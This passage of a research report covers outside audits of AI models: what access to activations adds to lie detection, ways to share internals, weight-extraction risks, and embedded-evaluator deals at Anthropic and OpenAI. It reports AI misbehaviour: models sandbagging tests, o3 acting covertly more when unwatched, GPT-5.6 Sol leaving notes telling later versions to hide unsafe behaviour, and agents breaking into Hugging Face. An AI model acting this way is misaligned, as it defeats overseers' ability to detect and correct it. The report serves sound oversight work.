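√(0.25/(n/2) + 0.25/(n/2)) = 1/√n

or 0.5 with four queries and 0.1 with a hundred. Reading the activations for those four queries doesn't tell the auditor how the model treats everyone else.

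#### Manipulated answers

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the model's answer to a query with its answer to a similar query. An auditor who saw only the answer did no better than chance (0.50), regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, and access to the layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it retained details of the query that later layers had lost.

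No amount of data could replace access here, because a plausible "yes" looks the same whichever query produced it. Activations have to match both the query and the answer. A developer could try to fake them too, but Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing one answer.

#### Lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used recorded conversations with four open-weight models, ranging in size from Mistral (24 billion parameters) to Qwen (72 billion). Users asked whether a statement was true, and the model had hidden instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

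Nearly all the benefit of access came from the activations closest to the output, recorded 97% of the way through the model. (The paper counts inward from the output, so it calls this the first hidden layer.) These activations raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each layer further from the output added 0.01 or less. The full activations weren't necessary for this gain, since the researchers averaged them over the reply and compressed them to 256 numbers. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

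The need for access also varied by model. Using only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral. Full access added 0.08 on Gemma and 0.21 on Mistral. Mistral was the only model for which more data could make up for the missing activations.

The probes did much worse on types of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and the most training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one type, in which a model gives a different answer from its usual one to a harmful request, the probes scored close to chance on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47). More training data usually lowered these scores slightly, and more access also lowered them for some types of lie. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned details of the type of lie they were trained on, perhaps including traces of the instruction to deceive.

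A probe's high score on one kind of lie is not evidence that it would detect a model hiding a goal of its own. This is a serious problem for audits, because auditors rarely have labelled examples of the deception that matters most.

The study has other limits. The classifiers in the first two tasks take five numbers as input and have fewer than 900 parameters, so the results may not carry over to language models. The contour plots show whichever of the 64 runs did best on the test data, but a real auditor can't choose a probe that way. Goyal and colleagues also tested only probes, so their results measure the value of access to raw activations without a dictionary.

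### Dictionaries compared with raw activations

An auditor who has activations can train a probe on them, or first convert them into SAE latents and train the probe on those. The encoder calculates the latents from the activations, so the latents can't contain any additional information, and they usually contain less. In the made-up "Paris" example from the first section, the activations were (2.9, 3.4, 2.0, 0.9) and the copy was (2.8, 3.4, 2.0, 1.0). The difference between the first and fourth numbers is 2.0 in the original and 1.8 in the copy. If that small discrepancy indicated a lie, a probe on the raw activations could learn to use it, but a probe on the three active latents could not.

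Latents may still be a better starting point in practice. If one latent closely matches the property in question, a probe may need fewer examples to find it, and the auditor can read the latent's label to see what the probe relies on. Experiments are needed to check whether this happens. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares probes on 1, 20 or 100 selected latents with probes on the full activations, using tasks such as sorting news stories by topic. It also includes probes on 20 random latents, which are a useful control because if they did nearly as well as selected ones, good accuracy would not show that the dictionary had isolated the topic.

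For audits, the evidence so far favours methods other than SAEs. In *AuditBench*, activation oracles helped more than SAEs, although both read the same kind of activations. In Zhong and colleagues' test, gradients helped but SAE latents did not. Szablewski and colleagues found so little valid signal from SAEs in their models that they left SAEs out of the main results. Google DeepMind had already made basic SAE research a lower priority by the time it released Gemma Scope 2.

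The comparison was not entirely fair to SAEs. Sheshadri and colleagues used Goodfire's SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B, and Zhong and colleagues used Google's for Gemma 2. Both sets were trained on the original models, before the behaviours were planted, so they may have had no good latent for those behaviours. A developer could train an SAE on the model under audit at a small cost compared with that of the audit, but none of these benchmarks measures how much that would help.

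A probe also requires the auditor to decide what to look for and collect examples before training it. With a labelled dictionary, the auditor can instead form a hypothesis by looking at which latents are active, as the agent did with AI regulation. But activation oracles can suggest hypotheses too, and did so more reliably in that case. The strongest remaining argument for dictionaries may be that people can check a latent's label against new text, whereas an oracle's answer is another language model's interpretation.

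### Which audits need internals

If an auditor wants to know how a model treats different groups or how often it makes a certain mistake, more queries usually help more than access to activations. The same is true when the model describes its behaviour honestly, or when the behaviour shows up in ordinary conversation. In all these cases the evidence is in the outputs, and the auditor mainly needs good prompts and enough outputs.

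Access to internals is more valuable when outputs are unreliable. It helped auditors predict decisions that a model explained falsely and detect answers that a developer had swapped. It also improved detection of familiar kinds of lies. But Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which deception probes with white-box access only slightly outperformed black-box methods.

The type of access also matters. Activations from a single layer, which an auditor could get through grey-box access, provided nearly all the gain in lie detection. The gradients that helped in *Pando* require white-box access or an interface that can compute them.

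The hardest models to audit are those that conceal a goal so well that their outputs never reveal it. The theoretical argument for white-box audits is strongest for these models, but there is little direct evidence to support it. The models in *AuditBench* deny their behaviours when asked but still display them in suitable situations, which is partly why clever prompting works so well. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one game from 2025 in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Auditors who can't rely on prompts would need a method that works on forms of deception nobody has labelled, and the probes in Goyal and colleagues' study did not work on these.

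## Ways to give access to internals without handing over the weights

In Goyal and colleagues' study of lie detection, activations from a single layer gave nearly all the benefit of full access. A developer could share such activations and keep the weights on its own computers. It could also run outsiders' experiments for them, let outsiders work in its offices, put the model on secure hardware, or publish a dictionary without the model. These arrangements differ in which steps of dictionary work they allow and in how easily the developer could influence the result.

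### An interface that returns activations

An ordinary API could be extended so that a researcher sends text and names a place in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 30. The developer's server would run the model, copy the activation vector at that place for each token, and return the vectors with the reply. Charnock and colleagues use the term "structured access" for controlled interfaces that allow deeper analysis while protecting against misuse.

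According to the access table in the first section, this would be enough to record activations, train a dictionary, collect the texts that activate each latent, and write and score labels. To test whether the model uses a latent, the researcher would also need an interface that accepts changed activations and runs the rest of the model from them.

These uses need very different amounts of data. In the trillion-parameter model from the cost estimate, one activation vector takes about 14 kilobytes. A lie-detection probe trained on 3,000 transcripts, with one averaged vector for each, needs 43 megabytes. A dictionary trained on 8 billion tokens needs 115 terabytes, which would take about 22 days to download at 60 megabytes a second. A developer could therefore set a data limit that allows probes but rules out dictionaries.

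Another kind of interface would return only text, but from a model whose activations the developer has changed. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy post written with the audit institute AVERI, calls this a steerable endpoint. For example, when Anthropic suppresses a model's representations of evaluation awareness in its own tests, outside evaluators would get a version of the model with the same suppression.

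Apollo Research wants this because a model may behave better when it identifies a situation as a test. In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing statements about being evaluated raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such statements lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary API doesn't allow this kind of editing. A steerable endpoint would also let researchers change the activations themselves, which matters if a model identifies a test without writing that down.

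The developer performs every computation with either interface. It could return activations from a different version of the model, and it would see all the auditor's queries. Goyal and colleagues expect activations to be harder to fake than answers. The auditor has even less to check on a steerable endpoint, and would need as a baseline at least a second setting that steers in an unrelated direction.

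### A remote service that runs the experiment

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a working example of deeper remote access to open-weight models. This shared computing service, supported by the US National Science Foundation, keeps large models loaded and runs experiments on them. Researchers write the experiments with nnsight, an open-source library. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes both the service and the library.

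NDIF's developers built the service partly because interpretability researchers were studying weak models. In a set of 184 papers, 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although much better open models were available. Loading a very large model requires many GPUs and considerable engineering, so NDIF loads it once for everyone.

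One of their examples uses Llama 3.1 8B and the unfinished sentence "The truth is the". The experiment runs as follows:

1. The researcher writes a few lines of Python that set three neurons in layer 16 to a value of 10 at the last token, and marks the model's output to be saved.
2. The nnsight library doesn't run these lines straight away. It converts them into an intervention graph, a list of operations with the places where each one reads a value from the model or writes one back.
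3. The library sends the graph to NDIF as a small text file.
4. NDIF runs the model and carries out each operation when the computation reaches that place.
5. NDIF returns only the values that the researcher marked. With the three neurons raised, the model reverses its meaning and produces a word such as "lie" instead of "truth".

The same method supports gradients and training loops, so it allows every step in the access table. A researcher could even train a dictionary on the server, without downloading 115 terabytes of activations. Avoiding such transfers also saves time in smaller experiments. NDIF was much faster at activation patching than Petals, an older service that sends activations to the user's computer for editing and then back again. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that NDIF also saved time compared with loading a model on a private machine, for models with 3 billion parameters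 or more.

Many researchers can share one loaded model because the graph leaves the original unchanged. Anthropic's internal system for similar work, Garçon, runs any code its researchers write, so sharing a model would be unsafe and each user needs a separate copy.

NDIF gives no access to closed models such as Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for companies to adopt the system while keeping their parameters secret, and encourage them to do so. A company would probably need stricter rules than NDIF's. NDIF protects its shared models by giving users a copy of the parameters, which is harmless for a model like Llama that anyone can download. For Claude, Anthropic would have to block operations that read the parameters and check what the returned values could reveal.

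Whoever runs the service could also alter the results. On NDIF, a sceptical researcher with enough hardware can download the same weights and repeat the experiment. Nobody outside Anthropic could do that for Claude. If Anthropic ran the service, it would also see each experiment and could work out what the auditor was looking for.

### Work on the developer's own machines

An auditor can also go to the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements that give independent evaluators employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. The two sides first agree on access, security and publication. The evaluators then work on the developer's systems, and the developer controls what information they can take away.

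If the agreement covers the developer's interpretability tools, evaluators could carry out every step in the access table without the activations leaving the building. They could also use dictionaries the developer has already trained. They would still depend on the developer for the right model and complete records, but they could question staff and follow up unexpected findings, which is hard to do through an API.

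Two early assessments show that being on site doesn't guarantee access to a model's internals. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Both projects were about monitoring and agent behaviour, and the published account mentions no work on activations.

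On-site work has its own security problem, because visiting evaluators may see or overhear things unrelated to the audit. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends vetting and supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work and, in some cases, requiring them to wait before joining a competitor.

### Private tests on secure hardware

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because questions that a developer sees may end up in a later model's training data and become useless. A secure enclave, which is a protected environment on a processor, lets an auditor run a private test on a private model without either side seeing what the other has put in.

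*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign messages that nobody else can forge. When the enclave starts, it computes and signs a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software it has loaded. The developer and the auditor each compare this fingerprint with the one for the software they agreed to use. If the two match, the developer sends in the model and the auditor sends in the questions, both encrypted. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it. Since the chip encrypts its memory, the company that owns the computer can't read the model or the questions.

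The code that runs the model may also be secret, so the auditor can't read it to check that it won't copy the questions. Trask and colleagues propose that the developer black out the secret parts, while the software checks that these parts use only operations from an approved list. None of the approved operations can send data out of the enclave.

They tested the system on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small closed model from Google, using a single Nvidia H100. The questions came from a reserve set of the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had processed before, and AVERI staff judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an earlier trial involving Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. That trial used GPT-2 and a public set of biology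 questions, so neither the model nor the questions needed protecting.

In principle, the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the enclave's guarantees. In the Gemini test, however, Google owned the model, ran the cloud service, and signed and verified the report on what software was running. Some of Google's code was proprietary and could not be inspected or checked against the approved list. AVERI knew about this code and accepted the arrangement. The enclave protected AVERI's questions better than a contract would have, but AVERI still had to trust Google on points that the hardware is supposed to prove.

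The auditors also saw no activations, so the test made none of the model-dependent interpretability steps possible.

Work on activations inside an enclave has so far used an open model. The think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs with an interpretability library from the UK AI Security Institute. The setup is designed to let an auditor record activations, steer the model and compute gradients, which would cover the whole access table, and to control what the auditor can export. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that encryption slowed this work by 33% to 38%. They write for Tinfoil, which supplied the secure computing service.

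That figure leaves out the slowdown from recording activations, because it compares encrypted and unencrypted runs that both record them. Recording is slow because the library has to turn off a shortcut that normally speeds up text generation. In one set of timings, a run took 0.445 seconds in the normal fast mode and 2.168 seconds with both recording and encryption, almost five times as long. If the trillion-parameter model slowed down as much, recording 8 billion tokens would cost about $5,400 instead of $1,100, which is still little compared with the price of an audit.

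*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface for such work, with a checkpoint that limits how much information can leave. The paper describes the underlying hardware as ready for use, but nobody has yet built and tested the interface.

Secure hardware could also help detect when a company audits one model and deploys another. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for Llama 3.1 in which the enclave signs the audit results and publishes them in a public register. Users can then check that the model they are talking to is the one that passed the audit.

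### A dictionary without its model

A developer could also publish a dictionary and its labels while keeping the model private. Outsiders could check, for instance, whether a latent is labeled as representing deception, but they could not test the label without knowing when the latent is active.

Publishing the latents' values on a large sample of text would solve part of this problem. If 100 latents are active on each token and each takes six bytes to record, the values for 10 million tokens, the sample size Paulo and colleagues used to write their labels, would fill about 6 gigabytes. Outsiders could then write their own labels and score them on passages they had set aside, but they could not try new texts or change a latent and watch the output.

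The developer would control the evidence more here than in any other arrangement. It would choose the texts and could leave out embarrassing latents, and nobody could confirm that the numbers came from the model. The developer could make selective reporting harder by publishing the dictionary first and then running it on texts chosen by outsiders.

An SAE dictionary also reveals the width of its model's activation vectors, which developers often keep secret, because each direction in the dictionary has the same number of entries as those vectors. A transcoder reveals more because it approximates what one of the model's components computes. A developer worried about this could release only the labels and the latents' values.

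### What rich outputs can reveal

The main objection to all these interfaces is that outsiders may be able to reconstruct part of a model if its developer releases too many of its numbers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that this can happen even through an ordinary commercial API. For less than $20, they recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, apart from a change of coordinates that no such attack can determine. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $200, and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000.

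OpenAI approved the extraction in advance, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

In a trillion-parameter model with activation vectors of 7,168 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the final layer would hold about 0.7 billion parameters, less than 0.1% of the total. Nobody could run the model with that layer alone. But the layer reveals the length of the activation vectors, which often indicates the model's total size, and that is commercially valuable information. Carlini and colleagues also warn that later attacks might recover more.

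An interface that returns activations and gradients would give an attacker much more information. Charnock and colleagues warn that white-box access could help someone recover internal parameters, or even weights. The evidence that it could expose weights is limited. According to a summary by Carlini and colleagues, the study that Charnock and colleagues cite on weights extracted the final layer of a model whose other layers were already public. Other researchers have made nearly exact copies of small networks from their gradients, but Carlini and colleagues point out that these methods don't work on production language models.

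Nobody seems to have measured how much the risk grows as access moves from black-box to white-box. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as an open question. A cautious developer can reasonably say that it doesn't know how much a month of access to activations would reveal.

The usual reply is that developers can reduce the risk without refusing access, for example by limiting how much data can leave. At 8 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 1 terabyte, so with a limit of 1 gigabyte a day it would take more than two and a half years to steal, even if the outputs contained nothing but weights. The final layer could still leave in a single day, so rate limits protect the whole model better than they protect small but revealing parts.

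Developers can also limit who gets access. Carlini and colleagues used a service open to any customer, while an audit would involve a few named people who have signed confidentiality agreements. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, access only to what the task requires, and logs of everything an evaluator does. For the most sensitive work, evaluators could use the developer's machines and take away only results the developer has checked for secrets. These measures make theft less likely, but most also let the developer watch the audit or hold back some of its results.

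### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for outside tests of dangerous abilities. The levels cover information and time as well as access to the model, because evaluators who get activations for a week without documentation may not be able to do much with them.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Outputs, chains of thought, earlier versions, versions without safety training, and filters on or off | Also log-probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, and the filters' responses | Also activations, gradients, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function, and direct access to the filters |
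| Information | Minimal, such as the system prompt and the topics excluded from training | Substantial, such as tool settings and how the company ran its own tests | Comprehensive, such as a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| When it might be suitable | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the test results |

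The time requirement alone would change current practice. Outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Charnock and colleagues consider Level 2 access "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, but it would not help with dictionaries. They classify observing activations as grey-box access, yet do not list it under Level 2, so an evaluator would need Level 3 access to record any activations.

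They treat Level 3 as experimental and suggest it for cases where a release decision depends on the results, or where privacy-preserving tools can reliably support white-box work. Evaluators would work either on site or through an API that keeps the parameters on the developer's servers. More documents would not fully replace this access, because some faults, such as backdoors, are very hard to find from outputs, even with the complete training data.

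### What outsiders have used on closed models

| Arrangement | On open-weight models | On closed frontier-company models |
|---|---|---|
| Interface that returns activations | Available through NDIF | Proposed |
| Steerable endpoint | Neuronpedia offers steering for some models | Anthropic steers its models in its own tests; proposed for outsiders |
| Remote experiments | NDIF | Anthropic's Garçon, for its own staff; proposed for outsiders |
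| On-site work | Not needed | METR at Anthropic, and METR with Redwood Research at OpenAI, to study monitoring and agents' behaviour |
| Secure hardware | Activations recorded from GLM-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with questions and answers only |
| Dictionary without its model | Goodfire's databases of passages for DeepSeek R1 can be read without running it | Examples for selected latents in Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 |

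Sources disagree about how much white-box access outsiders already have. Trask and colleagues write that many evaluators receive direct access to weights for work such as probing activations, but they name no example and add that this access tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. Charnock and colleagues reported in January 2026 that no external evaluator had piloted white-box methods on a closed model. Brundage and colleagues described grey-box and white-box access for third parties as "currently highly limited".

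*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what anyone has put in place. Technical limits explain only part of this gap. Researchers have recorded activations from a large open model inside an enclave and have run a closed model inside one, but nobody appears to have published a test that combines the two. The closed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fitted on one GPU, while a frontier model would need a cluster of secure machines. But Trask and colleagues found that the main bottleneck was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

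## Who sets the terms of access

Legal agreements determine what evaluators can examine and publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the finished model and a "railfree" version through an API, along with the raw chain of thought, a setup guide for its coding software and answers to a questionnaire. The list includes no weights or activations. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post.

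Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it, for instance by sabotaging its successor. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators with the same access as employees.

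Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed embedded evaluators in a September 2026 essay. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that his company would have them too. Both companies have since announced programmes with quite different terms.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to its internal systems. Reuters describes this access as roughly equivalent to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. According to Infobae, Anthropic's staff can share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

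Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. METR has much more freedom under these terms than it had in June, when OpenAI had to approve the whole post.

Most evaluators at Anthropic will have less access than METR:

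| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators can challenge publicly | None named |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, on evaluations and adversarial testing, and is in talks with Hugging Face.

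Anthropic has set out four conditions for anyone who evaluates frontier models. Evaluators need the expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because the model is only pretending to be aligned. They need financial and operational independence from the developer. Their access must include information about how the developer trained the model and how the model's safeguards work. They must also be free to publish their observations without prior restrictions. The first tier doesn't meet the last condition, because SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

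The company compares its scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the day-to-day work, but a bank examiner works for a public authority and the bank can't choose someone else. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Experts told Reuters that this made them concerned about evaluators' independence.

Publication was difficult to negotiate. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Some conflict is hard to avoid, because a trade secret may also be evidence about risk. For example, Anthropic treats information about its computing as commercially sensitive, but METR had wanted to verify such figures when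 it reviewed the risk report on Claude Opus 4.

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms let METR discuss redactions openly. It is less clear whether staff can speak to METR without their managers knowing.

METR also had to accept internal limits. The six work under enforceable agreements and can't share what they learn with the rest of METR's staff, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This reduces the risk of leaks, but the six also can't ask most of their colleagues to check their reasoning.

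### What the architecture exclusion could block

The ban on sharing model architecture matters because some interpretability work requires knowing how the model is built. Neither Reuters nor Infobae mentions activations or dictionaries, so what follows is an inference from the requirements in the access table, not a description of METR's actual terms.

| Work | Likely effect of the exclusion |
|---|---|
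| Look up labels in Anthropic's dictionaries | Little or none |
| Test a label on new texts | Little, if a tool returns the latent's values |
| Suppress or amplify a latent | Little, if a tool accepts the latent's number and a strength |
| Train a probe | Possible if Anthropic disguises the length of the activation vectors |
| Train a new SAE | Difficult, because its input has the same length as the activation vector |
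| Label individual neurons | Difficult, because their number and position reveal the model's design |
| Trace steps between layers | Probably blocked, unless Anthropic runs the tracing and hides the layout |

A single raw activation vector would reveal the model's width (7,168 numbers for the trillion-parameter model in the cost estimate). Anthropic could prevent this by compressing each vector before releasing it:

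y = Rx

Here x is the original vector and R is a secret table of random numbers that turns it into a vector y with, say, 256 numbers. A linear probe gives each number in y a weight and adds up the results. If the weights are w, its score is

w·y = w·(Rx) = (Rᵀw)·x

A linear probe on the compressed vector is therefore also a linear probe on the original, but METR never learns the original's length. Compression loses some information, because 256 numbers can't preserve every direction in a 7,168-dimensional space. The loss may be tolerable for simple probes, since the lie-detection study by Goyal and colleagues also compressed activations to 256 numbers and still found a large benefit.

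Compression would not help with circuit tracing. A full attribution graph reveals roughly how many layers the model has, and calculating the graph requires knowing how the attention blocks and MLPs are connected. If Anthropic ran the calculation and gave METR a simplified graph, METR could read it but could not check that Anthropic had calculated it correctly.

Under a strict reading of the exclusion, METR could test many of Anthropic's claims about individual latents, but only with Anthropic's dictionaries and tools. This would still be a large improvement on reading a system card. For example, METR could check whether a latent labelled "wrongdoing" is also active when a user has given permission for the action, but it could not easily train a second dictionary to see whether the latent reappears.

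### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Depending on the assessment, the resources include model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

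| Assessor | Subject | Team and length | Contact with OpenAI's staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | Six people for four months | People OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | — | Not among the access listed | Findings, subject to redactions |
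| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the team | People OpenAI approves | A report, subject to redactions, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | — | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Some findings as the work progresses |

#### Apollo Research

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, left instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

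Apollo will be able to query checkpoints and examine code, datasets and training results, including the available reasoning and rewards. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically difficult, create a security risk or reveal intellectual property, but not just because it would make the company look bad.

According to the terms quoted in thezvi, Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week during training. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the monitoring records. If there were no records and OpenAI declined to attest to the engineer's account, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions.

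The rule protects OpenAI against rumours and honest mistakes, but it also makes interviews less useful for finding problems that nobody recorded. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee who wanted to raise a concern privately would have good reason not to contact Apollo.

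#### METR

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results on tasks. It can query checkpoints, read records of the model's attempts and examine what OpenAI's monitors flagged. Within the agreed limits, METR chooses what to investigate and can revise its experiments as it learns more.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than METR wanted. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and in October it wrote that outside researchers should ideally have access comparable to an employee's to code and infrastructure, including training code. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle to a second assessment, which would cover monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

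METR could still find useful evidence within this limited scope. Many unwanted behaviours would first appear in a large training run, and METR can search for ones that OpenAI's own tests missed. But its findings will apply to one run, and OpenAI could train a later model differently.

#### Transluce

Transluce has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under these terms, Transluce staff will review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and reward hacking, and can also run some of their own. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as raw chains of thought, selected tests and a large number of transcripts.

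OpenAI decides whether to grant any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and workspace. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which is an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

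Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions. The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo considers internal use one of the main sources of severe risk, so the published report will leave out the models that may matter most. The board committee will receive the complete report, which gives people other than OpenAI's managers the chance to act on it, but the committee is still part of OpenAI.

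A longer follow-up of about eight weeks is planned for early 2027. It should give Transluce deeper access to the tests, as well as information about how the results influence decisions to release a model.

### Goodfire's different role

Of the four, Goodfire has the task most closely related to dictionaries and activations. The company will send interpretability researchers to OpenAI, where they will use Goodfire's software to monitor training runs and investigate unwanted behaviour. According to ITHome, they will have access to internal signals from models during training. This appears to be the first publicly announced arrangement in which a named outside group studies the internals of a closed frontier model.

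If a model begins to cheat at its tasks halfway through a training run, researchers with access to the run can compare activations from before and after the change to look for the cause. An auditor who receives only the finished model can't do this. Anthropic monitored the training of Claude Mythos Preview in a similar way.

Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make their models safer. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but unlike Apollo, it has not promised a public assessment of a particular claim. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in thezvi that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Contractors can find and fix serious faults, but outsiders should not treat Goodfire's work at OpenAI as an independent audit of model internals.

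The distinction also matters for later audits. Suppose OpenAI trained a model until Goodfire's tools no longer detected deception. The model might have stopped deceiving people, or it might have learned to deceive them in a way the tools miss. METR raised a similar concern about training pressure on a model's chain of thought. An auditor using the same tools would need to know whether OpenAI had trained the model against them.

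Goodfire also has commercial ties to the companies whose models it may study. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's models had caused security breaches. According to ITHome's summary of the report, a senior OpenAI manager suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or forming some other commercial partnership. That price would have been over four times the $1.25 billion valuation Goodfire announced in February.

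The companies did not reach a deal. Goodfire's management reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI employee who now studies neurons at Goodfire.

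Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, its first direct investment in another start-up. Amodei said the investment reflected the importance Anthropic gave to mechanistic interpretability. The sum is small compared with Goodfire's valuation, so it probably gives Anthropic little influence. Goodfire's need for customers is a more serious conflict of interest, because a company that hopes to sell to every large developer has a reason not to embarrass any of them.

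None of this shows that Goodfire would hide a problem. Its commitment to selling to several developers may protect it, since no single customer could then put it out of business. OpenAI's protocols for the programme include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which may also help. But Goodfire, the assessor with the deepest access to internals, also has the strongest commercial reasons to stay on good terms with developers. Apollo, METR and Transluce have promised or are expected to publish independent findings, but the descriptions of their access mention only queries, code, data and records, not activations.

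### The dispute over employee-level access

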